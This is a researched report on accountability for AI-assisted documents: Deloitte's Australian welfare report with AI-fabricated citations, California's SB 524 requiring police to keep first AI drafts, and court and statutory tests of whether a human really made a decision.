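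Emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official checked the draft three days before delivery and sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems: nine broken links and three problems with page numbers. The invented books had no links, so this check could not have caught them.

### The sources that did not exist

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked the department and Deloitte about some of them. The Final Report cited a book on welfare law by Lisa Burton Crawford six times, with page numbers each time, but Crawford confirmed that the book did not exist. The report also attributed a second invented book to her and an apparently invented article to Carolyn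 Adams, and it gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

Deloitte replied to the department that evening, apologising and saying that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist pointed out an error in the main text. The report quoted a judge on who must prove that a debt is owed, citing *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The court's orders contain neither the quotation nor the paragraphs that the report gave for it. The case number in the footnotes belongs to an unrelated migration case.

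The department then checked the footnotes one by one. Its spreadsheet marks more than 40 entries in the Final Report as "Review required". Some of the faults are trivial, such as a misspelt name, but for other entries the official could not find the source. The spreadsheet has columns for the official's finding, a working link and Deloitte's replacement, but none for whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. An entry marked "Accurate" therefore shows little more than that the source exists. The department also gave this mark to interview records that Deloitte held on file, so it sometimes took even the source's existence on trust.

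### Three uses of AI, one of them disclosed

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter dated 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The department runs the panel that agencies use to hire management consultants.

| What the AI did | Tool | Did the department agree beforehand? | Did the September version disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped to analyse the system's code | A GPT-4o toolchain on the department's own cloud | Yes | Yes |
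| Shortened a summary of the *Amato* case | MyAssist (Deloitte's in-house tool) and ChatGPT | No | No |
| Completed and formatted citations | MyAssist and ChatGPT | No | No |

Deloitte described the last two tasks as "publishing related". For the citations, staff gave the tools "the complete source list" and the draft footnotes, and asked them to complete the footnotes in the right style. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors, but missed others.

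This account does not explain why tools given a complete list of real sources would six times produce a book that was not on it. Either the list already contained invented books or the tools did not use it. One footnote, which the department's official marked "Accurate", has a web address that ends with the department's domain name repeated several times, each followed by "+2". Chatbots that search the web can leave fragments like this when someone copies their answers. If that happened here, an AI tool was also finding sources for the report, which is a bigger job than formatting them.

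Deloitte also told Finance that it had advised the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, disputed this in a letter of 8 September, part of a second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). She wrote that Deloitte had "at no point" attributed the errors to generative AI, and she asked the firm to correct the record and repay the final instalment.

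Region noted that the corrected report went online on 3 October, a Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), its methodology now mentioned the GPT-4o toolchain, which Deloitte had used for what it called "traceability and documentation gaps". *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* points out that the new version did not say AI had caused the errors. Deloitte had disclosed the use of AI that the department had approved but not the uses that produced the false citations, so readers could wrongly attribute those citations to the disclosed toolchain.

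On its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Deloitte had also rewritten its summary of *Amato* and edited the body of the report for clarity. Karp (2025) reported in the *Australian Financial Review* on 14 October that the revised version contained new citation errors. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 and now describes that update as addressing "identified corrections".

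### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte has always said that the errors do not affect its findings or recommendations. This may well be true of much of the report. Deloitte's main job was to compare software with the rules it was supposed to follow, and the evidence for that comes from code, internal documents and interviews, not law journals. Rudge himself thought the conclusions matched other evidence.

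But the way Deloitte repaired the footnotes weakens the claim that the findings were unaffected. On the day the journalist first called, Deloitte sent the department a list of replacements. It proposed replacing all six citations of the invented book with one real book chapter, without page numbers, and Adams's supposed article about social security with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. It did not propose changing any of the sentences that these sources were meant to support. If a sentence can stay the same when its source changes from a nonexistent book to a loosely related chapter, it was probably never based on that source. The findings would then be unaffected because some of the footnotes never supported them, and readers who trusted the report partly for its 141 footnotes would have been misled about how much research it was based on.

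To test the claim, a reader would need a record of where each passage in the report came from and who checked it. The September disclosure names a tool and the stage of work in which Deloitte used it, but this isn't enough to trace any single finding. It gives no information about the citations or the case summary. Deloitte sent the department marked-up copies of its revisions in an email headed "Not for distribution". These would show what Deloitte changed after the scandal, but a reader would also need the tools' first drafts to see what its staff had accepted from a machine.

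The code analysis matters more than the footnotes and is much harder to check. Anyone can look up a cited book, but checking whether an AI tool read the department's software correctly requires access to that software. In its letter to Finance, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output of both the code tools and MyAssist and had missed some errors. It then discussed errors in the citations but did not say whether the code analysis had any. The errors that became public are ones outsiders could find, so they are poor evidence of whether the code analysis was accurate.

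Engineers who had not read the report could test its findings about the software directly, without great expense, by picking 30 at random and tracing each one back to the code. Deloitte conducted what it called an independent review, under its own chief risk officer, but the changes it listed afterwards concern citations, the case summary and style.

### Who answered for the report

The released letters do not identify who ran the prompts or who reviewed the output, because officials removed most names. Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October in a letter from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who wrote that "appropriate actions are underway, in line with our internal policies". She did not say what the actions were or whom they concerned. If any individual was held accountable for the report, this probably happened inside the firm.

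Gorton accepted responsibility on the firm's behalf for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". Six weeks earlier, Deloitte had told Finance that staff reviewed the AI output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the remedy depends on which is correct. Deloitte needs a better review process if staff followed the existing one and still missed the errors, or a way to detect skipped reviews if they did not follow it.

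The firm repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the price, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), and kept about A$342,000. Rishniw had asked for the refund because the final instalment depended on a report of professional quality, so the amount reflects how the contract divided the payments, not how much harm the errors did. The errors also damaged Deloitte's reputation. Finance, which told senators it had learned of them from the media, called the firm's behaviour "troubling". It later wrote to every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year and asked the firm whether other clients had raised similar concerns, according to a news story reposted by amediadragon (2025).

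The department accepted and published the report, and the correspondence shows no consequence for any of its officials. When Deloitte sent a draft press statement for approval, the deputy secretary declined to comment on it because it rested on Deloitte's assurances. Her caution is understandable, because Deloitte was reviewing the department's system and an independent review is worthless if the officials under review rewrite it. But officials can check that a cited book exists and contains what the report attributes to it without changing the report's conclusions.

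Meanwhile, the department says it has started on the urgent actions that Deloitte's report identified. The welfare recipients whose payments the system can stop have the most at stake. In its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte accepts "no duty of care" to anyone other than the government, which would make it difficult for a recipient to hold the firm to account. Their protection comes from the department's judgement about what to do with the report and from a separate legal review of the system.

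A Canadian case suggests that the fault extended beyond one team in Canberra. Fortune (2025) reported in November that a million-dollar Deloitte report on the health workforce for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained fabricated research. At that point there was no public information about a refund. Deloitte's national firms are legally separate and each is liable only for its own acts, so the Australian firm's apology and refund created no obligation in Canada.

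### What Australian contracts now require

Model clauses on AI for government contracts already existed when Deloitte delivered its report. They required a supplier to get the buyer's approval for an AI system, as the law firm JWS (2025) explained on 1 July 2025, but they were optional, according to Oberon Review. When Rishniw complained about the undisclosed AI use, she cited Deloitte's failure to follow its internal policy on telling clients, not a term of the contract.

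The Australian Government tightened the rules in its *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* (2025), published that November. By the end of 2025, suppliers on the two main panels for consultants and contract staff would have to declare any planned use of AI. Standard clauses for other government contracts were due in early 2026, according to the government's *Appendix A*. Consultants would remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

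The Department of Finance has since added new terms to the panels' templates. An agency asking for quotes must choose whether to allow AI. If it does, the supplier must state which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The supplier may use only systems the agency has approved, and must check their output and keep detailed records. Under these terms, Deloitte would have broken its contract by using MyAssist without approval, and the department could have asked for records of what the tool did to the footnotes.

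Some gaps remain. A supplier declares its plans when it bids, but Deloitte's team didn't turn to AI for the citations until it was preparing the report for publication. Finance's summary of the terms refers to approved systems, so it is unclear whether a tool approved for analysing code could also write footnotes. Records also need to outlast the project, since the journalist first asked about Deloitte's report seven weeks after it was delivered. The law firm Mallesons notes that under the older model clauses, the supplier must provide records only while it is using AI to deliver the service. Finance's summary also includes no requirement for the supplier to tell the report's readers what the AI did.

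Even so, these terms go further than a new US clause on buying AI. That clause generally does not apply to tools that contractors use internally, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

Finance's 2026 guidance for its own staff requires them to disclose AI use when the content significantly influences decisions, could be mistaken for human work or has not been checked by an expert, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. They need not disclose routine drafting or summarising that a staff member reviews and approves. The guidance does not apply to consultants, but Deloitte's undisclosed tasks would fit this exemption quite well, because shortening a case summary and tidying footnotes look like routine work and Deloitte says its staff reviewed the results.

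## Police reports in California: a law that keeps the first AI draft

Deloitte eventually showed the Australian government what it had corrected in its report, but not what its AI tools had first written. Since 1 January 2026, California has required police departments to keep the first AI draft of any official report that an officer uses AI to write, for as long as they keep the report itself.

The law, SB 524, is a detailed legal model of a provenance record, and little in its design is specific to policing. A ministry could keep the first AI draft of a project rating, and a bank could keep the first AI draft of a credit memo. Police reports also face a tougher check than most official documents. The officer who signs a report is accountable for it, and a defence lawyer can question the officer about it in court and compare it with a recording of the incident.

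### From body camera to signature

Draft One is the most popular AI tool for drafting police reports, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Its maker, Axon, also sells Tasers and body cameras to police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process.

1. The officer stops recording, and the camera's audio goes to Axon's system, which transcribes it. Draft One is ready about five minutes later.
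2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest. They also choose a length, from about 200 words to 800.
3. The tool analyses the transcript and suggests details that may be missing. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
4. A language model writes the narrative, with bracketed gaps where the audio lacked something it needed.
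5. The officer discards the draft or accepts it, fills the gaps and edits the text.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and would testify to its accuracy. They then submit it or copy it into the department's own records system.

The tool does not process the video, so the draft will omit a nod or a knife on a table unless somebody mentions it. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. By default, the tool writes the draft in the first person, although it has only a transcript and some notes to work from.

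Departments can switch on extra safeguards. The tool can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting. It can also require changes to between 10% and 40% of the words. Deleted and rearranged words count as changes, so an officer could meet the 10% requirement on a 400-word draft by cutting one 40-word paragraph. Neither safeguard requires the officer to compare the draft with the recording.

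### A draft that disappeared "by design"

A July 2025 EFF investigation, based on records from dozens of police agencies, found that Axon's Draft One saved neither the AI draft nor the officer's later versions. The draft was lost once the officer had copied the text into another company's records system and closed the window. If the report contained a false sentence, the officer's memory was the only evidence of whether the officer or the AI had written it. An Axon product manager had told police customers that drafts were not saved "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for them.

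Axon's audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but little about what happened in between. Some departments could not count their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for a disclosure that each report contained.

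According to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended Draft One by saying it mirrors ordinary police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report. That rule is reasonable when an officer writes the draft, but less so when a company's software writes it and the officer edits it. Axon itself saw some value in comparing the versions. A document from Axon (2025), dated a month before EFF's report, describes assessing how the submitted report differed from Draft One's draft and storing the results.

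### What SB 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025. It became California Penal Code section 13663, which sets six main duties and limits.

Every AI-assisted report must name each AI program used and state that "this report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The notice can go on each page or in the body of the report. A prosecutor can see from the notice that AI was used, but not in which sentences. A department can search for the notice to find its AI-assisted reports.

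The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. Axon's standard acknowledgement, which departments can reword, is slightly weaker because the officer confirms only that the report accurately represents their recollection, and an honest officer can misremember. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a signature shows careful reading.

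The department must keep the first draft, which the law defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the report. The footage is particularly useful because a reader can check the report against a recording of the incident as well as against the first draft.

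An AI draft does not count as the officer's statement. Without this rule, if the draft described a red car and the officer corrected it to blue, a defence lawyer might present the draft as the officer's earlier account and ask why the story changed. That would give officers a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

Finally, suppliers may use police data only for the department's purposes or under a court order. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the worry that companies might otherwise train surveillance tools such as facial recognition on body-camera recordings. But suppliers may access the data for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy and "system refinement", which could cover much of product development.

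The section sets no penalty for breaking these rules. It also gives defendants no specific right to the first draft, so their lawyers would have to seek it under the ordinary rules on evidence. It applies only to tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into a general chatbot may fall outside it. People in law enforcement do use chatbots this way. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* describes a Chicago case in which a federal judge questioned the credibility of immigration agents. At least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report, and official accounts differed from the video.

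Utah passed the first state law on AI-written police reports. According to EFF, it requires a disclaimer and requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. Neither requirement gives readers an earlier version to compare with the final report.

### All the drafts, or only the first

An early version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), amended on 26 March before its first committee hearing on 8 April, would have preserved the whole history of a report, not just the first AI draft.

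| | Bill before the April 2025 hearing | Law in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts kept | Every draft before the final report | The first AI draft |
| Changes kept | Every change by the person preparing the report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, who changed the report, which footage | Who used the AI, which footage |
| Officer's signature | No requirement | Required |
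| Legal status of drafts | Not covered | Not the officer's statement |
| Limits on suppliers | None | Use of police data restricted |

By late June the bill covered only the first draft. Later amendments in the Assembly narrowed the audit trail, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025). The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which lobbies for police unions, had pushed for the narrower version. PORAC's president says in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that keeping every version would have burdened short-staffed departments and created broad liability.

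Storage cost is a poor argument against keeping every version. A 400-word draft takes up about 2,400 bytes, so ten versions of each of Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would fill about 72 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video. Liability is a more serious concern. Lawyers could ask about every version, including half-finished sentences that the officer never meant anyone to read. Officers who know that the system keeps every change may also edit less. But liability is partly the purpose of the record, since some of the lawyers' questions would be worth asking.

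The earlier text still causes confusion. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's note for public agencies, wrongly says they must keep all drafts and record who made edits.

### One theft report in three versions

Suppose a guard at a hardware store accuses a customer named Cole of stealing an $80 drill. While a police officer explains the accusation, Cole says "yeah" several times to show that he is listening. He also holds up a receipt without mentioning it, but the officer is looking at the guard. EFF has asked whether the tool might mistake this kind of "yeah" for a confession.

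| | AI's first draft (kept) | Officer's first edit (not kept) | Signed report (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accusation | "Cole confirmed that he took the drill." | "Cole said 'yeah' while I explained the accusation." | "Cole confirmed that he took the drill." |
| Cole's manner | A gap for the officer to fill | "Cole looked nervous." | "Cole looked nervous and kept glancing at the exit." |
| The receipt | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

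Between the second and third versions, a sergeant tells the officer that the prosecutor will want a clear admission, and the officer puts the AI's sentence back.

Comparing the two kept versions shows that the AI turned "yeah" into an admission, so Cole's lawyer knows which part of the recording to play. It also shows that the remark about his nerves came after the AI draft, so the lawyer can ask the officer what they saw. If the department compares many such pairs, it can calculate an override rate.

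However, the comparison hides the most damaging fact, which is that the officer noticed the AI's mistake about the drill, corrected it and then restored it. Because the sentence is identical in both kept versions, the officer appears to have accepted the mistake without noticing it. The March version of the bill would have preserved the correction. Keeping only two versions can also hide good work, such as replaying the recording twice and rightly leaving a sentence unchanged.

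Neither text mentions the receipt, and comparing drafts cannot reveal a fact missing from all of them. To find it, someone has to watch the video, which the audit trail identifies.

Some first drafts may not be "produced solely by artificial intelligence." An officer can type "nervous, kept glancing at the exit" into Draft One before it writes anything, and the tool will work those words into the narrative. A reader might then attribute the officer's observation to the AI. The audit trail shows that the officer added details, but Axon does not store what they were.

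### How Axon and the police have responded

When the bill became law, EFF saw three ways to comply: Axon could change Draft One, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using the product. Axon scheduled a December 2025 release for a feature that stores the original draft. This settled a disagreement among the bill's supporters. The California Public Defenders Association, the bill's sponsor, had told legislators that Draft One could already do everything the bill required, while EFF had found that it could not keep a first draft.

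The new feature is off by default, so that departments can update their policies before they start storing drafts. A California department that uses Draft One without switching the feature on will break the law unless it saves the drafts some other way. Another setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the footage behind it. Axon warns against using this setting if the department keeps reports longer than footage, because the draft will be deleted too early. Redacting a narrative when partly sealing a case also deletes the whole original draft. However, Axon has added log entries that show when someone downloads or deletes a draft or changes the storage settings.

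Fresno's police, among the first in the state to use the tool, expected little trouble complying. They told KVPR in October 2025 that they already had a disclosure, a signed acknowledgement and an audit trail. They still needed to store first drafts and to print the disclosure on every page instead of only the first page.

In December 2025, San Diego's police department barred officers from writing reports with AI tools it had not approved, and it had approved none. On 31 July 2026, it asked suppliers for information about such tools and estimated that a contract would cost $500,000 to $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). Police in nearby Chula Vista already use AI to write reports. Los Angeles has a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool, and its police department says officers will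 have to review their reports before submitting them.

None of this shows how many departments keep their first drafts. An auditor could find out by choosing 50 reports that carry the AI notice and asking for the first draft of each and the footage it was based on.

### Does the tool save time?

Police departments mainly want these tools to save time. Chula Vista's police chief estimates that officers spend three to five hours of each shift writing reports. In marketing material from Axon (2024), a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, says his department saves 67% of its writing time on average. If both figures held for the same officers, each would save about 2 to 3.3 hours per shift.

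The best test of whether AI saves officers time on reports is *No man's hand*, which Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues published in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology* in October 2024. They ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized police department, and set out their analysis plan in advance. Across 755 reports, AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers took. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

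The trial would probably have detected a saving anywhere near 67%, though it does not prove that the effect is exactly zero. Fort Collins might have measured time differently or used the tool mainly on simple reports. The tool has also changed since 2024, and officers can now add details before it writes. Even so, *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) finds little support for the claim.

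The time officers spend checking drafts probably explains part of the result. Replaying a 40-minute recording to verify a draft could easily take longer than the typing it saved. A department that reports large time savings should therefore find out whether its officers are checking less.

Accuracy matters more than speed, and the evidence on it is not encouraging. Adams told the Los Angeles Times that AI-generated reports scored significantly worse for accuracy in a more recent study of his. Fradella and White describe an Australian test in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, although she said on the recording that there were no threats. The reviewing officer caught the error, but was testing the tool on an old case and had good reason to look for mistakes.

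### The case for the tool and the case for the record

Police have arguments for Draft One besides the disputed time savings. San Diego's department is short of front-line officers and hopes AI might free some of them to answer calls. Some departments say AI-assisted reports are better than those officers write alone. Human reports contain errors too, and a transcript may preserve a witness's words better than an officer's memory at the end of a shift. Fresno began with misdemeanours only, and its deputy chief called the draft "nothing more than a template" in Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*.

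PORAC also argued that a notice on every page would stigmatise honest work and give defence lawyers an easy way to attack the report, even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar. The final law largely resolves the grammar objection, because its definition covers tools that draft narratives and excludes ordinary spell-checkers. The notice may still make some readers distrust a good report, but the officer can use the first draft to show that they corrected the AI's mistakes.

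Defence lawyers want the record because a police report shapes a case long before a trial. The public defenders told legislators that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on these reports when they file charges. Language models draw inferences, although an Oklahoma City detective has said that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard". The Assembly committee heard about a medical tool that labelled an HIV-positive patient an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard. If a police tool made a similar error, the first draft would show where it came from.

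Some police lawyers also want the record kept. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told a conference of police chiefs in October 2026 that they should be able to prove how a report was created, because "the software does not testify". He also warned that officers may check their first few AI drafts closely, then trust the tool more with each draft that looks right.

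Others think AI drafting is unacceptable whatever records are kept. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI assistance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes AI drafts partly because reading one may alter what an officer remembers. It wants officers to record their memories first, which SB 524 does not require. A department could ask officers to write a few lines from memory before they open Draft One, but it would need to store those lines elsewhere, because Axon does not keep the notes officers give the tool.

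## Legal tests of whether a person made the decision

A California police officer who signs an AI-drafted report confirms that its facts are true. But courts and lawmakers sometimes have to settle whether the person who signed or approved a document made a decision at all. Their answer can determine whether an official letter binds the government, or whether a rejected applicant can insist on a human review.

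### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that a computer generated from a template. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official who discussed it with Pintarich by phone.

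Celantano's note of the call records that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for the terms in writing so that he could take them to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the tax office sent the resulting letter without him reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The figure was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow the money and paid on time. A few months later the office demanded another $344,604.90 in interest, and eventually told him it had sent the letter in error.

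Celantano told the trial judge that he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He said he had made no decision about the interest because he thought he had no authority to cancel so much, though in fact he had that authority. Pintarich argued that the letter was the decision, so the office could not go back on it.

Pintarich lost his appeal by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with his reading of the letter, but held that a decision to cancel interest has two elements, "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter appeared to manifest a conclusion about the interest, but nobody had reached one. Celantano had, however, concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay, so the letter did contain a decision on that point.

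The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable. They thought the facts "quite unusual" and noted that showing a letter did not reflect a real conclusion would usually take evidence. Celantano's notes from the time supported his account. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or a promise that the office could not fairly break, but the court refused to consider this because he raised it too late. An agency in the same position might still lose on those grounds.

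Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have judged the letter objectively, by whether the official had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Celantano had the authority and was doing his job. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs and sends it without checking. That official could hardly say afterwards that the letter was "not a decision". Kerr also wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines increasingly produce decisions without human thought, and he doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

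Kerr seems to have been right to doubt it. The software in 2014 could only fill in sentences that somebody had written for the template, whereas a language model can write a promise that nobody at the agency has ever seen. The majority's approach also creates an awkward incentive, because the less attention officials pay to what their software sends out, the more easily the agency can disown it, if the agency can prove the inattention.

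### SCHUFA: a score that counted as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase the data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act, so the consumer, known only as OQ, sued the state, and the dispute reached the CJEU as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

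Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* explains that SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, argued that it made no such decisions because it supplied a number and the lender decided. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held instead that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The possible involvement of people at the bank did not matter because a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

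The court was partly trying to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have to ask the lender, which would not know how the score worked. SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty under these rules to explain it. Lölfing and Boardman state the broader lesson in their title, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

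How strongly a lender must rely on the score remains vague. Reliance in "almost all cases" is evidently enough, but the ruling sets no percentage. The CJEU took its description of lenders' behaviour from the German court that had referred the case and did not investigate that behaviour itself, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023). The CJEU then sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

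### One person's thoughts or many outcomes

The Australian majority looked for a conclusion in Celantano's mind, found none, and so concluded that there was no decision. The EU court instead looked at how the machine's output affected the consumer. Because the score usually determined the outcome, the court treated the score as the decision, without examining what any loan officer had thought.

The lack of human thought therefore meant that Pintarich could not hold the tax office to its letter, but that OQ could gain rights against SCHUFA. If an official approves an AI draft without reading it, the official might likewise have made no decision under Australian law, while an EU court might find that the software made one.

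The two approaches also need different evidence. A court applying Pintarich has to find out what one person was thinking at the time, and much of the evidence will come from an official whose employer may benefit from the answer. A court applying SCHUFA has to find out how often people follow the machine, which statistics can show even if every loan officer insists that they considered each case carefully. But the statistics can also mislead, because officers may agree with an accurate score after checking it thoroughly.

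### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

In February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations that decide whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

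Failing the test does not usually make a decision unlawful. An organisation can generally let software alone make a significant decision about a person if it informs them of it and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

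The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process "does not include an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" them. An "approve" button provides that opportunity even if the person clicking it doesn't read what they are approving. Since Parliament used different words for everyone else, "meaningful" presumably requires more than a chance to intervene.

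The ICO published its draft interpretation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) and took comments until 29 May. The draft's factors include when the person becomes involved, whether they can change the outcome, and whether they have suitable training and data, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). A reviewer who first sees a file after the rejection letter has gone out would probably fail on timing, however carefully they read it.

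Earlier ICO advice, from 2019, is more specific about rubber-stamping. It said that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. The ICO also wanted organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may effectively be solely automated (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). It is sensible to consider both conditions together, because routine agreement alone proves little but gives an organisation a reason to ask for proof of the reviewer's own work.

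The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *Humans in the lead* (2026), the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths advise public bodies that many decisions outside Article 22 still need human review under other rules. A council therefore cannot assume that putting a person in the process ends its duties.

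### "Principal basis" in the United States

The US test for federal agencies comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights or safety. An agency cannot avoid this label merely by having a person oversee the decision.

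An agency may still use high-impact AI, but it must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects and follow other minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An agency that neither follows these practices nor has a waiver must stop using the AI.

The federal guidance on AI use and procurement leaves common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, out of its definition of an AI system, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a note by the law firm Wiley. It is unclear whether the rules would cover an official whose word processor drafts a rating.

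The memorandum was still in use in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, applied it to recruitment. OPM wants agencies to use more AI and thinks tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

However, that conclusion depends on what the official does. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, AI may summarise applications without its output counting as the principal basis if the deciding official also reviews the applications themselves and relies on them. If officials ratify the AI output without such a review, it is the principal basis and the agency must treat the use as high-impact. An agency that concludes its use is not high-impact must document that conclusion for its chief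 AI officer.

OPM's version is easier to audit than the UK's because most computer systems record whether someone opened an application, but not whether their involvement was meaningful. However, a person can open a file without reading it. The agency may also have deleted the AI's proposal by the time anyone asks to see it. Under the US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI output that an agency relies on in a decision may be a federal record. But some of these records are "intermediary", and an agency may destroy them once it has created the next version. OPM requires hiring actions to remain documented and auditable, which is a good reason to keep the proposals.

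### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system more than the individual decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and scoring the creditworthiness of individuals (but not companies). Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override or disregard that output. Separately, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

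None of this requires a person to think about each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk uses, an organisation could comply with Article 14 even if its overseer did nothing on a particular afternoon.

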